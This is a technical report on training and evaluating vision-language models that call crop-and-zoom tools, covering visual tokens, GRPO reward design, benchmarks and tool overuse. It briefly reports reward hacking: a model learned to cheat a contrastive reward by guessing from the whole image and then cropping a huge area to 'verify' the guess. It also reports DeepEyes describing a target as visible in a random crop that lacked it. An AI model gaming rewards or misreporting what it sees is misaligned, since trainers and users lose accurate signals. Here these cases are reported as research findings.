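# When vision-language models should call image-inspection tools: training the choice and measuring it

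## What are image-inspection tools, and what does a model decide when it uses one?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes both images and text as input. An image-inspection tool is an operation on an image, such as cropping, zooming, rotating or adjusting the contrast, that the model can request while working towards an answer. Ordinary software carries out the request and gives the model the result as a new image. With crop-and-zoom, the most studied of these tools, the model specifies a box and receives that part of the image enlarged. This is useful because a VLM rarely works from a large image in full detail. Many questions don't need that detail, though, and for those the request is at best unnecessary.

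### From pixels to visual tokens

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and a VLM has to bring an image into the same form. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's open Qwen models do this. A vision encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A second, much smaller network compresses every 2×2 block of patches into one visual token, and the language model reads these tokens alongside the words of the question. In Qwen2.5-VL, the model behind most of the research on crop-and-zoom, a patch is 14 pixels wide. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ therefore becomes

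$$N = \frac{H \times W}{14 \times 14 \times 4}$$

visual tokens. By this formula, which *VTCBench* (2025) gives, an 896×896 image comes to 1,024 tokens, each covering 28×28 pixels. Other models are thriftier. Google's Gemma 3 averages the 4,096 patches of an image that size down to a fixed 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

Visual tokens use memory and computing time, so developers cap their number, and software shrinks any picture that exceeds the cap. Anthropic's *Vision*, a documentation page for the Claude models, lists the limits. Older Claude models accept up to 1,568 tokens per image, so a 3840×2160 photograph is shrunk to 1456×819. Newer ones accept up to 4,784 tokens, so the same photograph is shrunk to 2576×1449. In an example from Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, an A4 page scanned at only 130 dots per inch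 is already too large for the older models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepts larger images, up to 30,000 patches of 32×32 pixels at its most detailed setting, but the company's documentation still advises users to enlarge small text.

Suppose the 3840×2160 photograph shows a street with a shop sign to the right of centre, and the sign has a telephone number in digits 20 pixels high. When the photograph is shrunk to 1456×819, the digits are less than 8 pixels high. Each visual token now covers a square that was 74 pixels wide in the original, which is large enough to hold several digits and some of the wall behind them. Shrinking has also averaged the strokes of the digits together, and the model can't recover the lost detail by reasoning.

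### One call, step by step

A user asks for the telephone number on the sign. A tool call is one request to a tool, with its arguments. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, print the complete definition of a crop-and-zoom tool, and with that tool the exchange would go like this:

1. The model receives the shrunken photograph, the question and a written description of the tool.
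2. It writes some reasoning, for instance that the sign is right of centre and the digits are illegible.
3. It writes a call, which contains a label ("shop sign"), the number of the image and a box, [600, 400, 780, 580]. The four numbers are the left, top, right and bottom edges on a scale from 0 to 1000, whatever the size of the image.
4. Software reads the call. If the format is wrong, it returns an error message. Otherwise it cuts the box out of the original file and adds the crop, here 691×389 pixels, to the conversation. What comes back is the observation.
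5. The model now has the photograph, its own reasoning and the crop in front of it, and either answers or makes another call.

In the shrunken photograph, the box took up about 49 visual tokens. Cropped as a separate image, it takes up 350, and the digits are back to 20 pixels. This works only if the software crops from the original photograph. *Reinforcing VLMs to Use Tools for Detailed Visual Reasoning Under Resource Constraints* (Kumar, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had to save memory during training, so it cropped from pictures already reduced to 1,024 pixels on the long side. Enlarging such a crop gives the model more tokens for the region but no new detail.

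The crop also stays in the conversation, where space is limited. In *Mini-o3*, Lai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL that could hold 32,000 tokens at once. By default, the model accepted images of up to roughly 12 million pixels, or about 15,000 tokens each by the formula above. The team lowered the limit to 2 million pixels to make room for more calls.

A second user sends the same photograph and asks whether it shows a shopping street or a railway station. The shrunken version is enough to tell, so a direct answer (one without any tool call) saves the 350 tokens and the extra turn. Many questions about text don't need a tool either. Kumar and colleagues trained on TextVQA, a collection of questions about writing in photographs, and found that for many of them the model could read the words from the reduced image. Tool necessity, meaning whether a call is needed,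 depends on the model as well as the question, because models receive the same image at different resolutions. The newer Claude models receive the sign's digits at about 13 pixels, and GPT-6 Astra at its most detailed setting receives all 20.

### Whether, where and when to stop

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, write the whole exchange as a sequence:

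$$\tau = (z_1, v_1, \dots, z_K, v_K, z_{K+1}, \hat{y})$$

Here $z_i$ is a stretch of reasoning that ends in a call, $v_i$ is the crop that comes back, $z_{K+1}$ is the last stretch of reasoning and $\hat{y}$ is the answer. When the model answers directly, $K = 0$. The model makes three decisions that people often group together as "tool use": whether to call at all (whether $K$ is zero), where to look (the box in each $z_i$) and when to stop (how large $K$ gets).

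Models can fail at each of these separately. Ma and colleagues inspected questions that a trained Qwen2.5-VL got wrong both without the tool and with it on offer. They sampled 100 where the model had not called the tool, and judged that it should have in 82. In 99 others, the model had called the tool and still failed. It cropped the wrong place in 52, had the evidence in the crop but answered wrongly in 37, and still couldn't make out the target in 10. Because the sample includes only questions the model got wrong both ways, these counts don't give the overall rate of missed calls. As for stopping, Lai and colleagues allowed their model 6 turns per question in training and up to 32 in testing, and its accuracy on their hardest questions kept rising as the limit increased.

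The rest of this report is about whether a model should call a tool. A model can err by overuse, calling a tool when it should have answered directly, or by underuse, not calling one when it would have helped. Many open models almost always call the tool. The three that Zhao and colleagues tested did so on more than 94% of questions.

### From guided search to "thinking with images"

This choice has been part of the technique from the start. *V\** (Wu and Xie, 2023) addressed VLMs whose vision encoders were often trained on images of 224×224 or 336×336 pixels, in which small objects nearly disappear. In its system, SEAL, a question-answering model first checks whether its view of the whole image is enough. If it isn't, the model lists the objects needed to answer the question, and a separate search model looks for them by cutting the image into quarters, ranking the quarters by how likely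 each is to contain the target, and repeating this inside them.

Wu and Xie used 100,000 example questions to teach the first model when to ask for a search. The questions were about objects absent from the image or smaller than 20×20 pixels, and the correct response was to say that the question had no answer yet and name the missing objects. The model overused search from the start. On MM-Vet, a general test of VLMs, adding search lowered the score from 30.4 to 27.7. Wu and Xie suspected noise in the scoring, but they also noticed that some questions triggered searches for items in diagrams, which the search model had never learned to find.

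In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which crop, zoom and rotate images while reasoning, without a separate search model. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) named the approach and listed redundant tool calls among its limitations. The open models *DeepEyes* (2025) and Pixel Reasoner followed in May, and Lai and colleagues' Mini-o3 in September. *LogT* (2026) compares several of these open models and notes that all of them start from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and have zoom as their only tool. Conclusions drawn from them may therefore not apply to tool use in general.

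### How training rewards a call

Developers usually train the behaviour in one or two stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to reproduce example solutions, including the tool calls. Lai and colleagues wrote six examples by hand, had an existing VLM imitate them on new questions, and kept the roughly 6,000 attempts that ended in a correct answer. When they skipped this stage, their model gave short responses with few calls. DeepEyes was trained without SFT, but Lai and colleagues report that it makes only about one call per question on a benchmark of large images.

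The second stage is reinforcement learning, which requires questions with known answers but does not require example solutions. The model attempts each question several times, and each complete attempt, including any tool calls, is a rollout. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, it is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.

Most of this research uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that came out of DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO values a rollout entirely by comparison with other rollouts on the same question. For $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

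$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to increase

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

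The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $o_i$ on question $q$ under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated the rollout. Training raises the ratio when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio much further than $\epsilon$ from 1 in a single update.

Take four rollouts on the telephone number:

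| Rollout | What the model does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crops the sign, reads the number correctly | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Crops a different sign, answers wrongly | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Answers directly, wrongly | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Answers directly, wrongly | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so rollout 1's advantage is (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73. (Some programs divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when they compute the standard deviation, which makes it 0.5 and the advantages +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) points out this ambiguity.) The reasoning, the box and the answer in rollout 1 all get the same +1.73 because the model wrote them. Kumar and colleagues stress that the training program has to leave the tokens of the returned crop out of the calculation, since the model didn't write those.

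Calling comes out ahead on this question, as it should. On the question about the street, suppose that two rollouts call, two answer directly and all four are right. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the needless calls are not penalised. (A small constant in the denominator prevents a division by zero.) If one of the direct answers is wrong, the other three rollouts get +0.58 each, so the two needless calls earn exactly as much as the remaining direct answer. A pure outcome reward is the same whether a call produced the right answer or merely came before it.

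### Benchmarks and the two test conditions

Four benchmarks appear throughout this research. The oldest is V\*, which Wu and Xie built from 191 photographs averaging 2246×1582 pixels. Of its multiple-choice questions, 115 are about an attribute of a small object, such as its colour or material, and 76 are about the relative position of two objects. Guessing scores 36% and people score 99%. OpenAI reported 95.7% for its 2025 models, which leaves little room for improvement.

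V\* scores are also noisy, because the benchmark is so small that a single question is worth half a percentage point. For the same untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, Lai and colleagues report 75.5%, Zhao and colleagues 78.5% and Kumar and colleagues 79.1%. If one method leads another by three points on V\* and the two scores come from different papers, the lead is very weak evidence that the method is better.

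HR-Bench comes in 4K and 8K versions. According to *Focus When Necessary* (2026), half of its questions are about one object and half are about comparing several. *Divide, Conquer and Combine* (2024) introduced the benchmark. In its tests, people's scores rose from 82.0% at 4K to 86.8% at 8K, while those of the 76-billion-parameter InternVL-2 fell from 71.0% to 61.4%.

Lai and colleagues designed VisualProbe to be difficult, with small targets, many similar objects nearby and open-ended questions instead of multiple choice. *Self-Prophetic Decoding to Unlock Visual Search in LVLMs* (2026) reports 141 easy, 268 medium and 106 hard test questions, and *InSight-o3* (2025) reports that the hard images average 4944×3980 pixels.

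*MME-RealWorld* (2024) is much larger and more varied, with 29,429 questions on 13,366 images in 43 subtasks. Researchers often use it to check whether a model trained on visual search has kept its other abilities. V\*, HR-Bench and VisualProbe consist of questions where a closer look should help, so a model loses little by calling a tool on every question.

Lai and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent, for the original Qwen2.5-VL and for Mini-o3:

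| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mini-o3 |
|---|---|---|
| V\* | 75.5 | 88.2 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 68.2 | 77.5 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| VisualProbe, easy | 39.1 | 67.0 |
| VisualProbe, medium | 26.0 | 50.4 |
| VisualProbe, hard | 23.9 | 48.0 |
| MME-RealWorld | 57.3 | 65.5 |

It is tempting to credit the tool with the difference. But Mini-o3 has had thousands of extra training questions as well as a tool, and the table can't separate the two. Ma and colleagues get around this by testing one and the same model twice. In the tool-free condition it answers from the original image with no tool on offer. In the tool-available condition it receives the tool's description and may call or not. The difference in accuracy is

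$$G = Acc_{\mathrm{w}} - Acc_{\mathrm{wo}}$$

with the tool-available accuracy first (this $G$ has nothing to do with the number of rollouts). Each question can also change sides between the two tests. A gain is a question that the model gets wrong without the tool and right with it, and a harm is the reverse. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly without the tool, and offering the tool produces 8 gains and 5 harms, its accuracy rises by 3 points. A model with 3 gains and no harms shows the same 3 points.

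## What does a closer look add, and what can it spoil?

A crop changes three things at once. It may contain pixels the model never received because software had shrunk the image. It also spreads the region over more visual tokens, even if the pixels are the same, and removes the surroundings. Researchers have credited each of these changes with the improvement from zooming. It matters which explanation is right, because if only missing pixels counted, a model that had received the image at full size would never need to zoom.

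Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HiDe*, argue that cropping helps by removing the target's surroundings. When they enlarged whole V\* images without cropping them, accuracy barely improved, and on questions about two objects it sometimes fell. When they kept the images at their usual size and blanked out more and more of the area around the targets, accuracy rose steadily. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) reports a similar effect in scenes crowded with objects of the same kind. Models first picked a region and then answered from a crop of it, which left fewer objects to confuse with the target. The 14-billion-parameter InternVL3 gained 16.9 points this way, but cropping also changed the size of the target, so removing the surroundings may not explain the whole gain.

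### One failure, eight second looks

*What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the contributions question by question. The team tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B on V\*, TextVQA and ZoomBench, another collection of questions about small details. Each model first answered from the whole image, at sizes from one seventeenth of the original pixel count up to full size. If the answer was wrong, the team added a crop of the correct region from the original file. A question counted as a rescued failure if this crop fixed the answer and a crop of a random region did not. There were 2,753 rescued failures, counting each model and image size separately.

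The team then kept the first view fixed and tried eight versions of the second look on every failure. Each version had a sham control that applied the same operation to a random region of the same size. A failure counted as fixed if the model gave the correct answer more probability than all the alternatives combined. The table shows the percentage of failures that each version fixed, with the sham result in brackets, for V\* and ZoomBench images that had lost at least half their pixels. "Stored tokens" are the visual tokens that the model had already computed for the region, so using them doesn't require running the vision encoder again.

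| Second look | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored tokens, added to the full image | 4 (1) | 9 (4) | 8 (1) |
| Stored tokens alone, new positions | 13 (7) | 21 (14) | 25 (14) |
| Stored tokens alone, original positions | 14 (6) | 21 (15) | 27 (16) |
| Shrunken image with the background blanked out | 23 (9) | 38 (15) | 32 (15) |
| Crop of the shrunken image, not enlarged | 20 (2) | 27 (4) | 21 (2) |
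| Crop of the original, reduced to the same size | 20 (1) | 27 (4) | 22 (2) |
| Crop of the shrunken image, enlarged | 67 (1) | 65 (2) | 74 (2) |
| Crop of the original, at the same enlarged size | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last row is 100 by definition, since these are the failures that such a crop fixes. In the row above it, enlarging pixels the model had already seen fixed at least about two thirds of the failures, although it adds tokens but no information. Even when the first view had one seventeenth as many pixels as the original, enlarging fixed 47 to 73% of the failures, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 1 to 3% for a random region.

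One of these questions was about the colour of a bag. A person can see in the small crop that the bag is purple, but Qwen2.5-VL named the colour only after the same pixels were enlarged eight times per side. For a question about a dog, cropping without enlarging was enough. To identify a spider on a sail, the model needed the original pixels, and it took the spider for a bird in every second look that didn't use them.

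Ge and colleagues assigned each failure to the least demanding second look that fixed it when a sham version of that look did not. With images shrunk 17-fold, 23% of the failures on V\* needed new pixels, compared with 41% on ZoomBench and 50% on TextVQA. With fourfold shrinking, the figures were 12%, 23% and 23%. Each doubling of the shrinkage multiplied the odds of needing new pixels by 1.5 to 1.6. On V\* and ZoomBench, target size did not affect those odds, but small targets were more likely to need enlarging.

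This partly settles the disagreement. Liu and colleagues allowed Qwen2.5-VL up to 16,384 visual tokens per image, enough for a typical V\* photograph at full size. Near full size, blanking out the background fixes many failures. Enlarging their images gave more tokens to the background as well as the target. In a separate test they found that even blank padding lowers accuracy, so the extra background may have cancelled the benefit of giving the target more tokens.

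### How much to enlarge, and when to bother

Enlarging a region $m$ times per side gives it about $m^2$ times as many tokens. Ge and colleagues tried values of $m$ up to 32 on the failures from the smallest first views. For objects, enlarging the pixels already seen reached 90% of its best result at 6 to 12 times per side, or 36 to 144 times the tokens. For text, 4 times per side was enough, and going from 8 to 32 times lowered the score by 16 to 18 points.

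A 17-fold loss of pixels is roughly a fourfold reduction per side, so the best enlargement for objects goes well past the original size. Enlarging also helps when the crop has its original pixels. Rendering that crop at twice its own size fixed 8 to 27 percentage points more of the object failures, though it added no information. Counting a failure as fixed if any magnification or second look that takes less compute corrected it, 68 to 94% of the failures could be fixed without new pixels. This count is generous because it allows many attempts per question, but random regions fixed only 2 to 14% with the same number of magnifications.

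Kumar and colleagues therefore lost less than one might expect by cropping from reduced pictures instead of the originals. Text is the main exception. The street photograph with the telephone number lost about 6 in 7 of its pixels, and when pictures were shrunk ninefold, about a third of the TextVQA failures needed the original.

How much a perfectly placed crop helps depends on how far the image was shrunk and how small the target is. On TextVQA, it raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 43.9% to 70.1% when images were shrunk 18-fold, but only from 76.4% to 78.6% at full size, where Qwen3-VL gained nothing. On V\*, where the targets are tiny, the two Qwen models still gained 11 to 15 points at full size. Knowing whether the software shrank the image is therefore not enough to decide when to call the tool, because a target can be fully present in the input and still occupy too few tokens for the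 model to read.

One simulated policy first enlarges the pixels the model has already seen, then fetches the original image only if the model's confidence in its answer stays below 0.9. On the V\* and ZoomBench failures with images shrunk 17-fold, it fetched the original in 36 to 68% of cases and kept 81 to 98% of the rescues. The policy was tested only on questions where zooming helps, so it can't be used to decide whether a model should zoom at all.

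These results all assume a correct box, and the value of a call depends heavily on whether the model can choose one. When the models chose the region themselves from the smallest first view, their boxes covered the centre of the target on only 19 to 62% of questions. Of the failures that a correct crop had fixed, 33 to 78% were not fixed by any second look that used the models' own boxes.

### Muffins, chihuahuas and boxes that are too small

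*Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (Helm and Gurevych, 2026) introduces a dataset that directly measures how accurately a model aims its zoom. Each image is a square grid of numbered cells, and each cell contains either a muffin or a chihuahua, whose eyes and snout look like blueberries close up. The grids range from a single cell to 16×16, and the images from 1,024 to 8,192 pixels per side. The two tasks are to identify what is in a given cell and to find the cell that holds the only muffin. The correct region is known exactly for each of the 3,600 questions.

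If $A_t$ is the target area and $A_p$ the area of the model's box, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A_t \cap A_p|}{|A_p|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A_t \cap A_p|}{|A_t|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A_t \cap A_p|}{|A_t \cup A_p|}$$

Precision is the share of the box that lies on the target, and recall is the share of the target that lies in the box. IoU (intersection over union) penalises both low precision and low recall. A box twice as wide and twice as high as the target, with the target inside it, has 100% recall and 25% precision. A box that lies inside the target and covers a quarter of it has 25% recall and 100% precision. Both have an IoU of 25%, but only the first shows the model the whole target.

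On the questions about a given cell, leaving out the single-cell grids, Mini-o3 had the highest precision of eight models (45%), but its recall was 65% and its accuracy 77%. The best model trained with Helm and Gurevych's method had a precision of 34%, a recall of 93% and an accuracy of 88%. Across the eight models, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with recall, 0.53 with IoU and 0.43 with precision. This is a small sample of models, all descended from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and within a single model the three measures track accuracy about equally well. Still, the result makes sense, because a box that misses the target leaves out the detail needed to answer, whereas an oversized box only wastes some tokens. *MRD* (2025) found a related problem on V\*, where crops of 112 pixels worked best overall but sometimes cut objects into pieces that models failed to recognise.

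Helm and Gurevych also used the idea of a better and a worse box in training. When the model answers correctly after a call, their program draws another box nearby and computes how likely the model's subsequent text $M_2$ would have been if that crop had come back instead:

$$\tilde r_{\mathrm{tool}} = \log \frac{2\,P(M_2 \mid S)}{P(M_2 \mid S) + P(M_2 \mid S')}$$

Here $S$ is the conversation up to and including the real crop, and $S'$ is the same conversation with the other box and its crop. The value is zero if the two crops make the text equally likely and positive if the real one makes it more likely. In practice the program computes this token by token, limits the influence of outliers and squeezes the sum into a number $r_{\mathrm{tool}}$ between −1 and 1. The full reward is

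$$r = r_{\mathrm{acc}} + 0.1 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}] \cdot r_{\mathrm{tool}}$$

where $r_{\mathrm{acc}}$ rewards a correct answer. For the first 30% of training the other box doesn't overlap the real one. After that the overlap grows to an IoU of 0.175, which makes the comparison harder. Without this step the model learned to cheat. It guessed from the whole image, cropped a huge area to "verify" the guess and then repeated it, which made the text very likely given the real crop.

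After further training with correctness as the only reward, the model averaged 77.1% on V\*, both versions of HR-Bench and MME-RealWorld with at most one call per question. In the same team's tests, Mini-o3 scored 75.9%, as did a model that had received a flat bonus for any call before a correct answer. The contrastive part therefore added about one percentage point over the flat bonus. That gain didn't carry over to Google's Gemma 4, where the contrastive version scored lowest among the tool-using models.

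### How a call spoils a right answer

In tests by Ge and colleagues, even a perfectly placed crop turned a confident correct answer into a failure on 2 to 6% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

A badly placed zoom can make a trivial question hard. In single-cell grids, the muffin or chihuahua fills the whole picture, so there is nothing to search for. On 100 such images at the largest size, Helm and Gurevych's best model called the tool 99% of the time, and 96% of its zooms went to the small cell number in the corner. In one case it cropped the number almost perfectly and then called the muffin a chihuahua. Over all single-cell grids, its accuracy was 79.0% without the tool and 74.3% with it. On 8×8 grids, where the model needed to search, the tool raised its accuracy from 72.3% to 86.8%.

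DeepEyes usually fails to detect a wrong box and inspect the image again, which makes the error matter more. When Zhao and colleagues replaced its first crop with a random one that lacked the target, its response still described the target as visible in 98.8% of cases.

Cropping to one object can lead to a wrong answer when the question is about two. *LookWise* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the question requires seeing both a steel ladder and a wagon. An existing method that crops wherever the model's attention is strongest finds the ladder but leaves out the wagon, so the crop doesn't show how the two are placed relative to each other.

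Cropping two objects separately doesn't necessarily help a model judge their relative position. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL the relevant regions of V\* images as a sequence of crops, accuracy on attributes rose from 80.9% to 94.8%, but accuracy on relative position fell from 76.3% to 73.7%, a difference of only two questions out of 76. There is stronger evidence in the model's score when the same regions were put together in their original arrangement, which was 88.2% on position, eleven questions more than with the sequence. The model had the full image throughout, so the separate crops seem to have kept it from using the layout shown there.

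Legible text can also distract a model. Shen and colleagues asked a model what is prohibited when driving on a street, and it correctly answered "speeding" from the whole photograph. When they added a crop of a road sign reading "SLOW DOWN", it answered "slow down", which is what drivers should do. The sign was relevant and the model read it correctly, but it repeated the sign's words instead of answering the question.

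Shen and colleagues tried to avoid such cases by cropping only when the model gave its first answer a low probability. On A-OKVQA, a test of general knowledge about photographs, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 71.96% with crops for every question and 73.10% with crops for only 32% of them. But the team chose the probability threshold using A-OKVQA itself. A fixed threshold of 0.92 gave 72.05%, so cropping selectively may improve accuracy only slightly.

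### Why calls take time

With each call, the model writes more text and receives a new image. The vision encoder processes the crop, and then, in a step called prefill, the language model runs the resulting tokens through all its layers before it can write the next word.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Visual KV Cache Reuse for Efficient Multi-Turn Iterative Multimodal Reasoning*, found that image encoding and prefill took up half of Mini-o3's running time on VisualProbe. Much of this work is repeated, since successive crops often overlap. When a crop covered more than a fifth of the view it came from, their system reused stored results where it could, and total time fell by 28% with no loss of accuracy.

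The written reasoning also takes time. When Liu and colleagues ran the 191 questions of V\* on one machine, plain Qwen2.5-VL took about 7 minutes and DeepEyes took 40. They attribute much of the difference to DeepEyes' long chains of reasoning.

Calling a tool selectively saves time only if the model skips enough calls. Shen and colleagues' method cut the time for A-OKVQA from 26 minutes to 12.5. On V\*, where it still cropped for 77% of questions, the time rose from 64 minutes to 78, presumably because the model now attempted an answer to each of those questions before cropping.

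## Why do models learn to call the tool always or never?

Ideally, a model would call the tool to read the telephone number and answer the question about the street directly. Training often produces something cruder: a model that calls on every question or one that has stopped calling. Both outcomes follow from how GRPO compares rollouts. Suppose that a share $p$ of the rollouts on a question call the tool, and that they earn $r_c$ on average while direct answers earn $r_d$. The average reward is $p\,r_c + (1-p)\,r_d$, and the calling rollouts differ from it by

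$$(1-p)(r_c - r_d)$$

on average. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of this number but not its sign. If calls earn less than direct answers, training makes them rarer, and if they earn more, training makes them more frequent. Whether the question needed a call doesn't enter the calculation. The same parameters also handle every question, so a habit learned on one kind of question can spread to the others.

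### Early calls usually lose

With a pure outcome reward, $r_c$ and $r_d$ are the accuracy with and without a call, and a model that has never practised with the tool is much less accurate when it calls. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, described the tools to an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that it used them in 20.2% of its attempts at the training questions. Of the attempts that used a tool, 40.6% ran into an error, 36.2% ended in a wrong answer and 23.2% were correct. Without a tool, 49.5% were correct. If these rates held on every question, a call would have an average advantage of −0.42 and a direct answer +0.11.

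Su and colleagues tried using SFT to teach the model to call the tool before reinforcement learning. After training on 7,500 example solutions, 5,500 of them with tool calls, the model began reinforcement learning with a call rate of about 55%. With an outcome reward alone, that rate fell to zero within 240 updates. When the team skipped SFT, the call rate started at about 20% and also fell to zero, even with a bonus for using the tool. The team calls this a learning trap because failed calls make further calls less likely, so the model never gets the practice it needs to make them succeed, and many training questions don't need the tool anyway.

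Helm and Gurevych repeated the experiment with Pixel Reasoner's SFT checkpoint, using VisualProbe's training questions and rewarding only accuracy. The model called the tool in 60 to 90% of rollouts at first, but the rate began to fall about a third of the way through training and ended near zero. Models first trained with a bonus for tool use still scored about 2 to 3 points higher with the tool than without it after the same accuracy-only training. An outcome reward therefore doesn't always make tool use collapse. Much seems to depend on how well the model's calls work when accuracy-only training begins.

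A small model can fail to write the call correctly. Kumar and colleagues first had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL write its calls in JSON, a strict data format, and mark the region to zoom into with a box in pixel coordinates. It invented arguments, broke the format and zoomed into tiny, meaningless regions. During training it gradually lost the ability to use the tool, and in the later stages it collapsed completely. The team switched to a simpler format in which the model names a single point and receives a 400×400-pixel crop around it, so a less precise call could still return something useful.

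The choice of questions mattered as well. Kumar and colleagues used the reward

$$R = R_{\mathrm{correct}} + R_{\mathrm{format}} + 0.1\,R_{\mathrm{tool}}$$

in which $R_{\mathrm{tool}}$ rewards any zoom that runs, even one that shows nothing relevant. On the full TextVQA training set of about 34,600 questions, the model still learned not to zoom, which suggests that a call cost it more than the bonus was worth. The team then kept only the roughly 4,000 questions that the original model had failed in all eight attempts. A direct answer earns almost nothing on such questions, so a call has little to lose, and the model learned to zoom with no bonus at all. But its accuracy on V\* was 71.7%, below the untrained model's 74.4%. A broader selection of 7,800 questions, together with the bonus, raised V\* to 80.1%, while accuracy on TextVQA itself fell from 79.3% to 73.4%.

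Collapse can also come from a mistake in the reward. *S1-VL* (2026), which trains a model for scientific images, used a tool score that gave full marks to a rollout with no calls, and the model learned never to call the tool. The corrected score gives no marks for zero calls, full marks for one call, and fewer marks with each further call. A separate bonus rewards calling at least once.

### What a tool bonus rewards

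The obvious remedy is to pay the model for using the tool. *DeepEyes* does this with the reward

$$R(\tau) = R_{\mathrm{acc}}(\tau) + R_{\mathrm{format}}(\tau) + \mathbb{1}[R_{\mathrm{acc}}(\tau) > 0]\; R_{\mathrm{tool}}(\tau)$$

where $R_{\mathrm{acc}}$ rewards a correct answer, $R_{\mathrm{format}}$ penalises badly formatted output, and $R_{\mathrm{tool}}$ is a bonus for calling the tool at least once. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so a wrong answer earns no bonus. The team expected this condition to discourage unnecessary calls.

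But the condition checks whether the answer is right, and on an easy question it nearly always is. Take the question about the street again, with two rollouts that call, two that answer directly, and all four correct. Under a pure outcome reward, every advantage was zero. With a bonus $b$, the rewards are $1+b$, $1+b$, 1 and 1. Their mean is $1+b/2$ and their standard deviation is $b/2$, so each calling rollout has the advantage

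$$A = \frac{(1+b) - (1+b/2)}{b/2} = 1$$

and each direct answer has −1. The bonus cancels out, which means that a bonus of 0.01 pushes as hard as a bonus of 1 (apart from the small constant in the denominator). Once three of the four rollouts call, they get +0.58 each and the remaining direct answer gets −1.73, although it is correct and cheaper. The pressure stops only when all four call. At that point every advantage is zero again, and nothing draws the model back towards answering directly.

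On questions that the model sometimes gets wrong, the size of the bonus does matter. If calling rollouts are correct with probability $a_c$ and direct answers with probability $a_d$, calling pays when

$$a_c(1+b) > a_d$$

With a bonus as large as the reward for the answer ($b=1$), calling the tool brings more reward even if it cuts accuracy almost in half. But Su and colleagues measured an average accuracy for the untrained model of 23.2% with the tool and 49.5% without it, so even with the reward doubled, the model would get slightly more by not calling. The bonus alone may therefore not be enough to make a model that uses the tool badly start calling it. The DeepEyes team also filtered its visual-search questions, keeping those that the model could answer when given the correct region, and dropped questions that it always or never got right. When the model was trained on the search questions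 alone, filtering raised accuracy on V\* from 86.9% to 91.6%.

When the team trained DeepEyes without the bonus, the model soon stopped zooming. The table compares this with a bonus for any call and with the published version, along with two models that had no tool (accuracy in per cent):

| Training | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
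| Reinforcement learning with text-only reasoning | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |
| With the tool, no bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| With the tool, bonus for any call | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| With the tool, bonus only if correct | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

The version trained with the conditional bonus scored highest of the three tool-trained versions, but a lack of zooming doesn't explain why the version without a bonus scored only 53.4%. The untrained model scored 15 points higher and the model that reasoned only in text scored 22 points higher, though neither zoomed at all.

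DeepEyes made fewer calls per question in the last part of training, which its developers interpret as a sign that it had become selective. But it could have made fewer calls per question while still using the tool on just as many questions. Its average of about one call per question is what one would expect from a bonus that rewards only the first call. The calls also added little when Zhao and colleagues repeated the training with the released code. Accuracy with the tool was 2.2 points higher than without it on V\*, 2.0 lower on HR-Bench 4K and 1.0 higher on HR-Bench 8K.

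Su and colleagues designed a bonus that shrinks as calls become common. They started from two constraints: on every question at least a share $H$ of the rollouts should use the tool, and no rollout should use it more than $N$ times. They turned these into the reward

$$r' = r + \alpha \max(H - \rho, 0)\,\mathbb{1}[n > 0] + \beta \min(N - n, 0)$$

where $r$ is the outcome reward, $\rho$ is the share of rollouts on the question that call the tool, and $n$ is the number of calls in this rollout. The first added term is the "curiosity" bonus and the second is a penalty for extra calls. The maximum and minimum switch each term off when its constraint holds. Otherwise the second term would reward a model for making fewer calls than the limit allows.

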